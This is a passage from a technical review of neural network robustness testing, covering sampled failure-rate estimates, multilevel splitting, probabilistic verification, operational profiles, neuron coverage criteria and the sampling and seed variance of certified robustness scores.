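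Suppose a network fails under every perturbation for 5% of the inputs it will receive, and under none for the other 95%. A tester who picks 10 of these inputs at random and tries 1,000 perturbations of each runs 10,000 tests but still has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failure. Trying a million perturbations of each input would not change that chance. Testing 59 random inputs with one perturbation each would reduce it to below 5%.

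The general formula shows why. With m inputs and k perturbations of each, the estimated overall failure rate has variance

B/m + W/(m·k)

where B measures how much the failure rate differs from input to input, and W is the average variance of a single test around one input. More perturbations shrink only the second term. In the example B is 0.0475 and W is zero, so with 10 inputs the standard error is 6.9 percentage points whatever the value of k. For a fixed number of runs, one perturbation of each of as many inputs as possible gives the most precise estimate. Testers often do the opposite because perturbations cost nothing, while each new input needs a label.

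Even a precise estimate of the overall failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few inputs. A rate of 0.1% may mean that every input fails under 0.1% of its perturbations, or that one input in 1,000 fails under all of them.

Scores that separate robustness around each input from robustness across inputs are hard to interpret. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) criticize the usual guarantee for combining a tolerated share of bad perturbations around each input, a permitted error in the statistical test of that share, and a count over inputs. Each tolerance needs its own justification. They propose a single figure, "tower robustness", named after the rule that the average of the per-input rates equals the overall rate. This figure is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which inputs are weak.

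### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Running three million tests to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate may be practical, but running the three billion needed for a limit of one in a billion often isn't. Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, reaches rare failures in stages. It needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing, such as the network's output for another class minus its output for the original class.

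The three-unit network with tolerance 0.499 shows the steps. The score is the output itself.

1. Draw many random strengths and keep the tenth with the highest outputs. These have outputs above about 0.4 and lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Copy the survivors until the original number is restored, then move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the output below 0.4. This spreads the copies over the whole stretch.
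3. Keep the highest tenth again. These have outputs above about 0.49 and lie between 0.495 and 0.505.
4. Repeat once more. The survivors now have outputs above 0.499, so they are failures.

If one tenth of the samples survive each of three stages, the failure rate is p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A failure rate of one in ten billion would take ten stages. At Webb and colleagues' settings, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample at each stage, ten stages take roughly 100 million runs. Plain random testing would need ten billion runs to produce one failure on average.

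They tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 of its properties and found counterexamples to 172. Ten billion plain samples per property missed the counterexamples to 8 of those 172. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 and none to the other 328, and typically took 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. It also worked on an image classifier with about two million weights, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

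When a property has no counterexamples, the stages would continue forever, so the method stops once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports zero. That zero depends on the assumption that the samples can move towards the failures, so it isn't a confidence bound like the one from 2,995 independent tests. If the three-unit network with tolerance 0.6 had an extra spike, a millionth wide, at s = 0.8, the first 10,000 samples would have a 1% chance of hitting it. If they missed, the surviving samples would gather around the harmless peak at 0.5, and the method would report zero.

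### Sampled and proved results on the same network

Webb and colleagues also compared splitting with a verifier on an MNIST network during robust training. They recorded the share of 50 test images that the verifier proved robust at radius 0.1, and the share for which splitting reported a failure probability of zero at that radius. The true share of robust images lies between the two, since splitting, like an attack, may miss a failure. Splitting also gave results at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, where the verifier ran out of memory.

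A more direct check needs the exact failure rate. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) computes it with Exact Count, an algorithm that splits the input region until it can prove each part entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volumes. The paper compares Exact Count with RoMA, a sampling method that records the runner-up class's confidence on thousands of perturbations, fits a bell curve to these values and calculates the failure probability from the curve.

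On the six small networks where Exact Count finished within 24 hours, its robust share and RoMA's sampled estimate never differed by more than one percentage point. For one network, the exact share was 79.12% and the estimate was 79.24%. Exact Count timed out on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where RoMA took at most 16 minutes and estimated robust shares of 97.2% to 99.2%.

The agreement is good, but the problem was easy because the six networks failed on 11% to 95% of their inputs. At those rates, counting failures among 10,000 samples would be about as accurate. An estimate that is off by one percentage point would be useless for checking a limit of 0.001. RoMA also overstated robustness on four of the six networks. For the most robust network, it estimated a failure rate of 9.64% when the true rate was 10.60%. The comparison doesn't test the far end of the fitted curve, which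 is the part that matters for rare failures.

Levy and colleagues also compared sampled estimates with exact values for two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, so each sentence had a finite number of variants. Sampling 500 variants of each of 500 sentences gave robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94% for the two models. Testing every variant of all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The sampled averages were close to the exact ones even though the bell curve did not fit these data.

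Newer verifiers compute the probability itself. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for regions that are provably safe and regions that are provably unsafe, which together give a guaranteed range for the probability. Suppose a verifier proves the three-unit network safe at tolerance 0.4 for strengths up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upward, and proves that every strength between 0.46 and 0.54 fails. Then p lies between 0.08 and 0.20, with no statistical uncertainty.

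A verifier can also rely on sampling. *BaB-prob* (2025) presents a branch-and-bound verifier for Gaussian noise that gave the correct answers on two toy networks, whereas PROVEN left some true properties unproved. But BaB-prob's verifier estimates the probabilities of its regions by random sampling, so its verdicts also hold only with a stated confidence.

In 2019, Mangal and colleagues proposed a different combination but reported no experiments. A verifier would rule out the regions that can't contain failures, and the tests would sample only the remainder. In the running example, the remainder is the range between 0.4 and 0.6, where half the strengths fail. Twenty tests there would miss every failure about once in a million attempts, compared with 12% of the time over the full range. If 2,995 tests in that fifth of the range all passed, the limit on p for the whole range would be 0.0002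 instead of 0.001.

### Operational profiles

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into cells, estimate the failure rate in each cell, and weight it by the probability that an input falls there:

overall failure rate = sum over cells of (probability of the cell × failure rate in the cell)

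Here is an invented example with two cells:

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.59% |

Fog is rare but causes most of the failures. On a coast with fog 40% of the time, the same network would fail on 2.06% of inputs. Upper limits on the failure rate from tests without a failure combine in the same way. If 2,995 tests in clear air and 299 in fog all pass, the limits are 0.1% and 1%, and the overall limit for the original profile is 0.19%. Confidence in the overall limit is only 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

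Zhao and colleagues make their cells smaller than the distance between differently labelled data points, so that each cell should have a single correct label. In a demonstration with points in a square, they used 62,500 cells. Weighting the cells by how common inputs were in each raised the average failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the class boundary, where most errors occur. Their upper confidence bound of 0.4899% looks far too tight. Their formula gives this bound only if the number they list as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

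Images have too many pixels to divide up this way, so the study compressed MNIST digits to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs to 16, and examined only the most probable cells. The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. The study gave no confidence bounds for these figures.

Two of the assumptions are hard to accept. The first is that the data represent future use, but developers usually collect balanced data, with about as many examples of rare classes as of common ones. The second concerns cells with no labelled example, which are the majority. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network's own majority answer in such a cell is correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. They acknowledge this problem and suggest paying people to label suspicious regions. A cautious assessor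 could count every unexamined cell as a failure, but if the examined cells account for 99% of use, the estimated failure rate can never fall below 1%.

### Attackers and wrong distributions

Sampling takes relatively little computation and works on networks of any size or design, including those whose weights are secret. It also counts likelier failures more heavily. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is overly conservative, and that requiring robustness to most perturbations sacrifices less accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

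An attacker can choose perturbations rather than draw them at random. If one image in a box fools the network, an attacker who finds it can make the network fail every time, whatever the value of p. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the set of counterexamples may have probability zero, and that against a capable adversary the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common they are.

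Zhang and colleagues scored 229 trained networks under both random noise and attacks. Training against attacks usually improved both scores but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Training against random noise preserved more of that accuracy but protected less against attacks. A good score under random noise is therefore poor evidence that a network can withstand attacks.

Without an attacker, the main risk is that the tests draw perturbations from a different distribution than the one in use. In the running example, sampling fog strength uniformly gives p = 0.1, but on a road where the strength is always between 0.4 and 0.6, half of all inputs would fail. If no group of perturbations is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate under the test distribution. After 2,995 successes, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is still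 only 5% for c = 50.

The rule does not limit the failure rate on kinds of input that the tests leave out. Independent pixel noise has probability zero of producing any of the foggy images on the line between a clear frame and a fogged one, so a billion noise tests without a failure would put no limit on how often the network fails in fog.

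## Controlled experiments: does covering a network's neurons test its robustness?

A tester who draws random perturbations looks only at the network's inputs and outputs. Software engineers also check which lines of a program their tests run, because tests can't reveal a mistake in a line they never run. The share of lines that the tests run is called statement coverage. Stricter measures count the branches, or whole paths, that the tests follow.

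Counting the lines of code that tests run is of little use for a neural network, because the program is mostly multiplications and additions, a single image runs almost all of it, and the behaviour that matters depends on the weights. *DeepXplore* (2017), by the researchers who built VeriVis, instead counted the neurons (the "units" of the earlier examples) that tests activated. A neuron that no test has activated might hide a fault, just as an unexecuted line might.

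Researchers disagree about how well code coverage, the method neuron coverage is based on, works for ordinary software. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that higher code coverage may not correlate with finding more defects.

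### What the criteria count

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* notes that neuron coverage is the counterpart of statement coverage. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t above which a neuron counts as covered. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of sets of 100 ordinary images on eight networks, and it averaged 86% at t = 0, 23% at t = 0.2 and 1% at t = 0.75.

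Several later criteria come from DeepGauge, proposed in 2018, which first records each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data. In the table, N is the number of neurons, U is the number that exceed their training maximum in at least one test, and L is the number that fall below their training minimum in at least one test.

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above t / N |
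| k-multisection coverage | sections reached / (k · N), with each neuron's training range cut into k equal sections |
| Boundary coverage | (U + L) / (2N) |
| Strong-activation coverage (SNAC) | U / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer / N |
| Top-k patterns | number of different combinations of most active neurons (a count, not a share) |

Surprise adequacy compares a test input with the training data, using the list of neuron values that each input produces. One version estimates how densely the training inputs' lists lie around the new input's list, and defines surprise as −log(density). The other divides two distances:

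surprise(x) = (distance to the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class) / (distance to the nearest one that it puts in another class)

To measure surprise coverage, testers divide the range of surprise values into intervals and count how many contain a test. Yan and colleagues use 1,000 intervals, so full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests.

Sun and colleagues based their approach on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure that aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", two tests show this for the first condition if both have b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4 but only one has a > 3.

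For a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Sign-sign coverage counts pairs made up of a neuron i and a neuron j in the next layer. Two tests cover the pair if

- neuron i switches on or off between the tests,
- no other neuron in i's layer switches, and
- neuron j switches.

Three related criteria replace one or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in value.

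The rule requires the other neurons to keep their signs but lets their values change freely, so a pair of tests can be covered even when a different neuron caused the switch. This happens in Sun and colleagues' own worked example. A neuron j receives 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three neurons in the previous layer. Between two tests, a falls from 0.4 to 0, b rises from 0 to 2, and c stays at 0, so the input to j falls from 0.8 to −14 and j switches off. Sun and colleagues count an input of exactly zero as "on", so only the first of the three neurons switches, and the pair is covered. They present such a pair as evidence that the first neuron independently affects j. But switching off the first neuron alone would lower the input to j only to 0, which would leave j on, so it was the second neuron that switched j off.

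*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides DNNCov, a program that computes the MC/DC criteria and most of those in the table.

### Full coverage from two tests

The single test s = 1 already gives the three-unit network full neuron coverage at t = 0. Boundary coverage looks stricter, since it asks for values outside the training range in both directions. Suppose the training data had strengths from 0.1 to 0.9, and measure each unit's value before the ReLU:

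| Unit | Range in training | Value at s = 0 | Value at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.15 to 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | −0.65 to 0.15 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

The test s = 0 takes all three units below their training minimum, and s = 1 takes all three above their maximum. Boundary coverage is therefore (3 + 3)/(2 × 3) = 100%, and strong-activation coverage is 3/3 = 100%. The network outputs 0 on both tests. With tolerance 0.4, the failures lie between s = 0.45 and s = 0.55, far from both tests.

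Multisection coverage does better here. Suppose the training data span strengths s from 0 to 1. Each unit's value before the ReLU is s minus a constant, so dividing the three units' ranges into k sections divides the range of s into the same k sections. With k = 10, a tester can still reach 100% coverage and miss the failures by testing 0.42 and 0.58 in the two middle sections, since the output is 0.34 at both strengths. With k = 20, one section runs from 0.45 to 0.5, and every strength in it above 0.45 fails. Full coverage then finds the failure because the sections form a fine enough grid over s.

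This success doesn't carry over to networks with many inputs, because the criterion counts each neuron's sections separately. For example, a first layer of 784 neurons could copy the pixels of an MNIST digit, with every pixel ranging from 0 to 1 in the training data. If each neuron's range is divided into ten equal sections, ten uniformly grey images, one per section, give that layer 100% coverage but reach only ten of the 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations of sections.

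### One test set, a hundred networks

These examples show that tests with full coverage can still miss failures. In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested whether coverage nonetheless correlates with robustness in practice, using image classifiers and steering networks that are small by today's standards.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on each resulting set of adversarial images, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They then measured coverage by eight criteria, always on the standard MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set.

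They compared coverage with two measures of robustness. The first is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, calculated by multiplying the limits for each layer. This constant is valid but often far too large, as with the three-unit network, where it was 8 instead of 2. The second is the CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The score relies on sampling, so it isn't a proof. A robust network has a low Lipschitz constant and a high CLEVER score.

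They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which compares networks two at a time. It equals the share of pairs that both measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Neuron coverage and CLEVER had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the two measures rank about 35% of the pairs the same way and 65% in opposite ways, so networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, the only positive correlation was a weak one between strong-activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

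Dong and colleagues also found no link between how much a network's coverage rose after retraining and how much robustness it gained. They measured the rise in coverage by adding adversarial images to the test set, which confounds the comparison because either the larger set or the adversarial images can raise coverage. They also point out that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, may change the network in many other ways.

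The main comparison checks whether networks that activate more neurons on the same images are more robust. We can learn little about test sets from it, because each data set had only one. With ordinary programs, nobody would expect the better of two to be the one in which a fixed set of tests runs more lines.

### One network, many test sets

Harel-Canada and colleagues kept each network fixed and varied the tests. They used four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two steering networks, and built 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Each set started with equal numbers of images from each class, which an attack then perturbed. The attack's objective included an extra term that rewarded even activation across a layer, and raising the weight of this term made more neurons active.

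For each network, attack and threshold, the researchers calculated the correlation between the neuron coverage of a set of images and the share of those images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. The two strongly positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one ten-layer MNIST network under one attack. The same comparisons on a five-layer network of the same kind gave −0.23 and −0.18.

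The paper concludes that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected, but its figures support a weaker claim. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.10. The exception, −0.38, occurred at the threshold of zero, where most networks had nearly full coverage from the start, so coverage had little room to vary.

The way the test sets were built also favours a negative correlation. The attack has to both fool the network and spread the activation, and its average success rate fell steadily from 65% without the activation-spreading term to 35% at that term's highest weight. A negative correlation may therefore reflect a weakened attack rather than a property of test sets that happen to have high coverage.

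Their results on the images are stronger evidence against using coverage as a target. In 44 of 64 comparisons, higher coverage was associated with less natural images. Raising coverage also shifted the networks' predictions towards the classes that activate the most neurons anyway. A tester who aims for high coverage can therefore end up with unnatural images that mostly get the same few predictions.

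### Failures that add no coverage

Yan and colleagues studied coverage-guided searches for failures in eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They used all the kinds of criteria in the table, as well as surprise adequacy.

In one experiment, the researchers generated adversarial images, added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data, and retrained the network. They repeated this ten times. Coverage rose at every step, but robustness went up and down. The correlations (τ) between the coverage criteria and various attack measures all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. The experiment measured the coverage of *training* data, and the training set grew along with its coverage. A parallel series that added 250 randomly chosen adversarial images at each step would have separated the effect of coverage from that of size.

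They then compared DeepHunter, which alters images and keeps those that add coverage, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. Each produced 1,000 images per network. The networks misclassified 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images and 89% to 100% of PGD's, and PGD changed pixels much less. On MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.3 for PGD and at least 0.96 for DeepHunter. Comparing pixel changes makes DeepHunter look worse than it is, because it also rotates and shifts images. Turning a digit slightly can change a pixel from black to white without making the digit harder to read. Yan and colleagues accept that pixel distance is a poor measure here.

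Their most telling result, which doesn't rely on correlation, came from changing the gradient attack so that it limited the change in coverage while it searched. The attack still succeeded almost every time on every network. A test set can therefore omit nearly every failure with little effect on its coverage score. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short exploratory paper, had already suggested that this happens because adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images are sparse in it. The paper attributes the failures found by coverage-guided tools to the tools' search for adversarial inputs, not to their high coverage.

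The count of top-k patterns, one of the coverage criteria, measured little except the number of tests. It rose almost linearly as Yan and colleagues added images, and equally fast for adversarial and ordinary images.

Retraining on DeepHunter's images usually helped against new images of that kind but gave almost no protection against PGD. On the three MNIST networks, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0% after this retraining, whereas training against PGD raised it to between 10% and 31%. On the house-number networks, training against PGD lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images by about five points.

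A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), again found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), however, reported some positive conclusions about using coverage to judge how effective tests are.

### K-SNAC and the number of tests

Strong-activation coverage depends on a single extreme value per neuron, the highest in the training data. In 2025, Woo, Shin and colleagues, in *K-SNAC*, showed what follows from this. If the training and test images come from the same source, the highest value among all of them is equally likely to come from any image. The chance that a test image beats the training maximum is therefore

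(test images) / (training images + test images)

With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the expected coverage is 1.6% for 1,000 tests and 14.3% for 10,000, regardless of the network's behavior. In their experiments, this criterion had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of tests.

K-SNAC replaces the maximum with the neuron's mean plus k standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, k = 1.645 puts 5% of ordinary inputs above the threshold, and k = 2.326 puts 1% above it. Woo and colleagues tested 36 LeNet and ResNet networks, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training, on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 images. These are their correlations:

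| Compared with | K-SNAC, 5% threshold | K-SNAC, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CLEVER score (three versions) | −0.75, −0.68, −0.62 | −0.71, −0.66, −0.58 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.58 | 0.54 |

These correlations are much stronger than those in the older studies, but Woo and colleagues misinterpret their direction. They say the negative correlation with CLEVER means robustness rises with coverage. A high CLEVER score indicates that adversarial examples are far away, so a negative correlation means robustness *falls* as coverage rises. The positive correlation with the Lipschitz constant also indicates lower robustness at higher coverage. Dong and colleagues interpreted their negative correlations correctly.

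The experiment also tested networks with ordinary training on clean images and networks with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so a difference in coverage between the two groups could come from the weights or from the images. The analysis uses 600 data points, but they come from only 36 networks, and a network's Lipschitz constant is the same at every size of test set.

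Coverage correlates weakly with the number of tests because, if neuron values follow a bell curve as the method assumes, it is practically complete at 1,000 images, the smallest set in the experiment. If 5% of inputs exceed a neuron's threshold, the chance that none of 1,000 images does so is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. Even with the 1% threshold, the chance is only about 0.00004, so further tests can hardly raise coverage. Any remaining variation must come mainly from neurons that don't follow a bell curve or from test images that differ from the training data. Because the score hardly changes between 1,000 and 20,000 tests, testers can conveniently use it to compare networks, but not to decide when to stop testing.

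Woo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that K-SNAC finds more faults. They treat coverage as a diagnostic rather than a target, which seems sensible because an unusually inactive layer may be worth a closer look. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews another distribution-aware criterion, one that works layer by layer.

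### Correlation and adequacy

If a criterion ranked networks in exactly the same order as their true robustness, a developer could use it to pick the most robust of ten networks with little effort. The developer still wouldn't know whether the tests were sufficient for any of them, since even the most robust one might fail on perturbations that nobody tried.

A network can become less robust without any change in its hidden activations. Multiplying the three-unit network's three output coefficients by ten makes it violate a tolerance of 0.6 that it used to meet, but leaves the value of every hidden unit unchanged on every input. Any set of tests therefore gives the two networks the same neuron, multisection, boundary and top-k coverage of those units.

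An experiment on the adequacy of coverage would hold the network, the perturbation set and the number of tests fixed, vary only the coverage, and count how many known failures each test set finds. On a small network, a verifier could list the failing regions in advance.

In the three-unit network, two tests with uniformly random strengths have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of at least one hitting the failures between 0.45 and 0.55. Two tests with full boundary coverage never hit them, because one strength must be below 0.1 and the other above 0.9. If the failures were at strengths above 0.9, full boundary coverage would always find them, while two random tests would still have a 19% chance. The same criterion can therefore be much worse or much better than chance, depending on where the failures are. This may partly explain why the correlations in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study changed sign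 from one network to another.

### Criteria that ignore the network's structure

Criteria based on neurons are also inconvenient, because developers train a network many times and must measure coverage again for each new set of weights. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl make this point in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* and argue that testing gives more assurance when it also uses measures that don't depend on the network.

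One way to build such a measure is to train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers from which it can roughly redraw the image. Zhao and colleagues compressed MNIST digits to eight numbers this way for their reliability estimates. Dividing each number's range into ten bands gives 10⁸ cells, and a test set's coverage is the share of cells that contain a test. The 10,000 standard test images can occupy at most 0.01% of the cells. Many of the empty cells may not correspond to any digit a person would write, so 100% coverage isn't a sensible goal.

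Testers can instead require every combination of bands only for each *pair* of numbers. Eight numbers form 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 2,800 combinations. One image covers 28 of these, so testers need at least 100 images. The same counting applies to cells of an operational design domain, where named conditions such as rain or time of day replace the learned numbers.

This kind of coverage can show that a test set contains no thick, slanted sevens. Because it doesn't depend on the network's weights, it stays valid when they change, but it also gives a robust network and a fragile one the same score. It hardly measures coverage of small perturbations. Compression discards most pixel detail, so a whole ε-ball around a digit may fall into a single cell, in which case the original image alone counts as covering the whole ball.

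## Measurements on existing test sets: do their robustness scores carry over?

Most published robustness scores come from standard image test sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ε-balls around these test images stand in for the balls around future inputs, which nobody can formally describe. This works only if the score would be about the same on new images. A developer who retrains the network or expects other perturbations also needs to know how much those changes would affect the score.

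### The critical radius of each image

Certified accuracy measures robustness at a single radius, so it counts an image that barely passes the same as one that would withstand a perturbation five times as large. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which no perturbation changes the class. For the three-unit network with tolerance 0.4, the corresponding value is a perturbation strength of 0.45, because the output exceeds 0.4 just beyond that strength.

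They ran a binary search over 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A proof of robustness at one radius also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample rules out robustness at every larger one, so each result reduces the number of radii left to check. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the critical value lies between the two, and they record 0.003. A query that times out after an hour gives no answer, which can leave a wider gap. They ran two queries at once so that a slow one would not delay the search.

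The 12 networks are fully connected MNIST classifiers that verification researchers often use. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those it classified correctly, which gave 2,301 image-network pairs. A time-out or another error left a gap wider than one step in only 61 of these pairs. The search took about 8,100 processor hours, or 11 months on a single core.

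The critical values give the share of images on which a network is robust at every radius, and the ranking of networks can change with the radius. At a radius of 0.012, a common choice in the literature, one network was robust on all of its correctly classified training images and another on 93% of them. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

### Training images and test images

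Training adjusts the weights to fit the training images, so a network might be more robust around those images than around new ones. Bosman and colleagues compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference, at any radius, between the shares of images that are robust in each group. They found no significant difference for any of the 12 networks. They suggest that measuring the training images is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness.

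The test doesn't support that strong a claim. With about 97 images in each group, the result is significant only if the shares of robust images differ by nearly 20 percentage points at some radius. A network that was robust on 90% of training images and 75% of test images could easily show no significant difference.

There may be a small drop on test images. The mean critical value was lower on them for ten networks and equal for the other two, and across all 12 it fell from 0.059 to 0.055. These 12 results aren't independent, because every network was tested on the same images, and a slightly harder batch of test images would lower most of the averages together. Confirming a drop of this size for a typical network in the group would take roughly 800 images of each kind.

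The fragile images also differed more from network to network in the test set than in the training set. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical values was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Images chosen because they are fragile for one network may therefore be a poor stress test for another.

### The log-normal fit and the most fragile images

If the critical values followed a known curve, a tester could measure 100 images and calculate how many others would fail at any radius. Bosman and colleagues tried the log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and the same statistical test did not reject it for 11 of the 12 networks. Liu and colleagues, whose run-time check rejects inputs with a small provable radius, had reported that the values for some of their networks looked normally distributed.

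With 400 images per network, the test no longer supported the log-normal curve. Bosman and colleagues blame the test, which they call overly conservative for large samples. But a larger sample makes the test more sensitive, so it may have detected a real departure from the curve. Recording the values in steps of 0.002 could also have contributed.

The fit is least reliable for the most fragile images, which matter most for safety. One of the 11 networks had a mean critical value of 0.071 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal curve with that mean and spread puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.003. Yet the lowest recorded value was 0.001 in both the sample of 97 training images and the sample of 98 test images. A time-out could have made these values too low, but time-outs rarely affected the results. One such image would have little effect on the statistical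 test, because one image in 97 changes the share of robust images by only about one percentage point.

The results also apply only to small MNIST networks. Bosman and colleagues excluded the study's CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison. For those networks, the verifier could not answer any query for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network and its training.

### Sampling error

Even when test images are a random sample of future inputs, the score varies with the sample. If a share r of n images pass, the 95% margin of error is about

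1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For a certified accuracy of 90%, the margins are:

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points |

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which fails for scores close to 100% on small samples. For a score r above 50%, *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) requires the sample size n to exceed 9r/(1 − r). A score of 90% therefore needs more than 81 images, and 99% needs more than 891. If every image passes, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so the zero-failure bound applies instead. The MNIST network that was robust on all 99 of its training images at radius 0.012 could still fail on up to 3% of similar images.

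Verification is slow, so many studies use only 100 images. A difference of three or four points between two networks is then weak evidence that one is more robust, unless the researchers compare them image by image. With 10,000 images, sampling error is usually smaller than the uncertainty from undecided inputs. For the six networks analyzed with α,β-CROWN in the 2026 contest, the margin of sampling error was at most one point, while time-outs left up to 14% of the images undecided.

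### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so changing it produces a different network even with the same data and method. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, each with a different seed, and another ten to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, which they shrank to the size of MNIST digits. They stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars, so the networks in each group were almost equally accurate.

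They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. To see whether networks that scored well on some images also scored well on others, they calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the first 50 images and their scores on the last 50.

| Images | Radius | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
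| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points, although the standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one of these networks to another.

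The spread looks less extreme as a difference in radius. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean score falls by about 30 points for each additional 0.001, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius the verifier can prove.

The scores also count a time-out the same as a counterexample. The MNIST scores drop sharply at a radius of about 0.007, while Bosman and colleagues found mean critical values between 0.027 and 0.073. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but many of the missing proofs may be time-outs. In that case the seeds changed how easy the networks were to verify, but perhaps not how robust they were. Attacking the same images would help distinguish the two effects.

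Le and Cao conclude from the weak Mars correlations that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. The evidence is thin. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.8. Each half contained only 50 images, so sampling error could hide differences of about six points between seeds.

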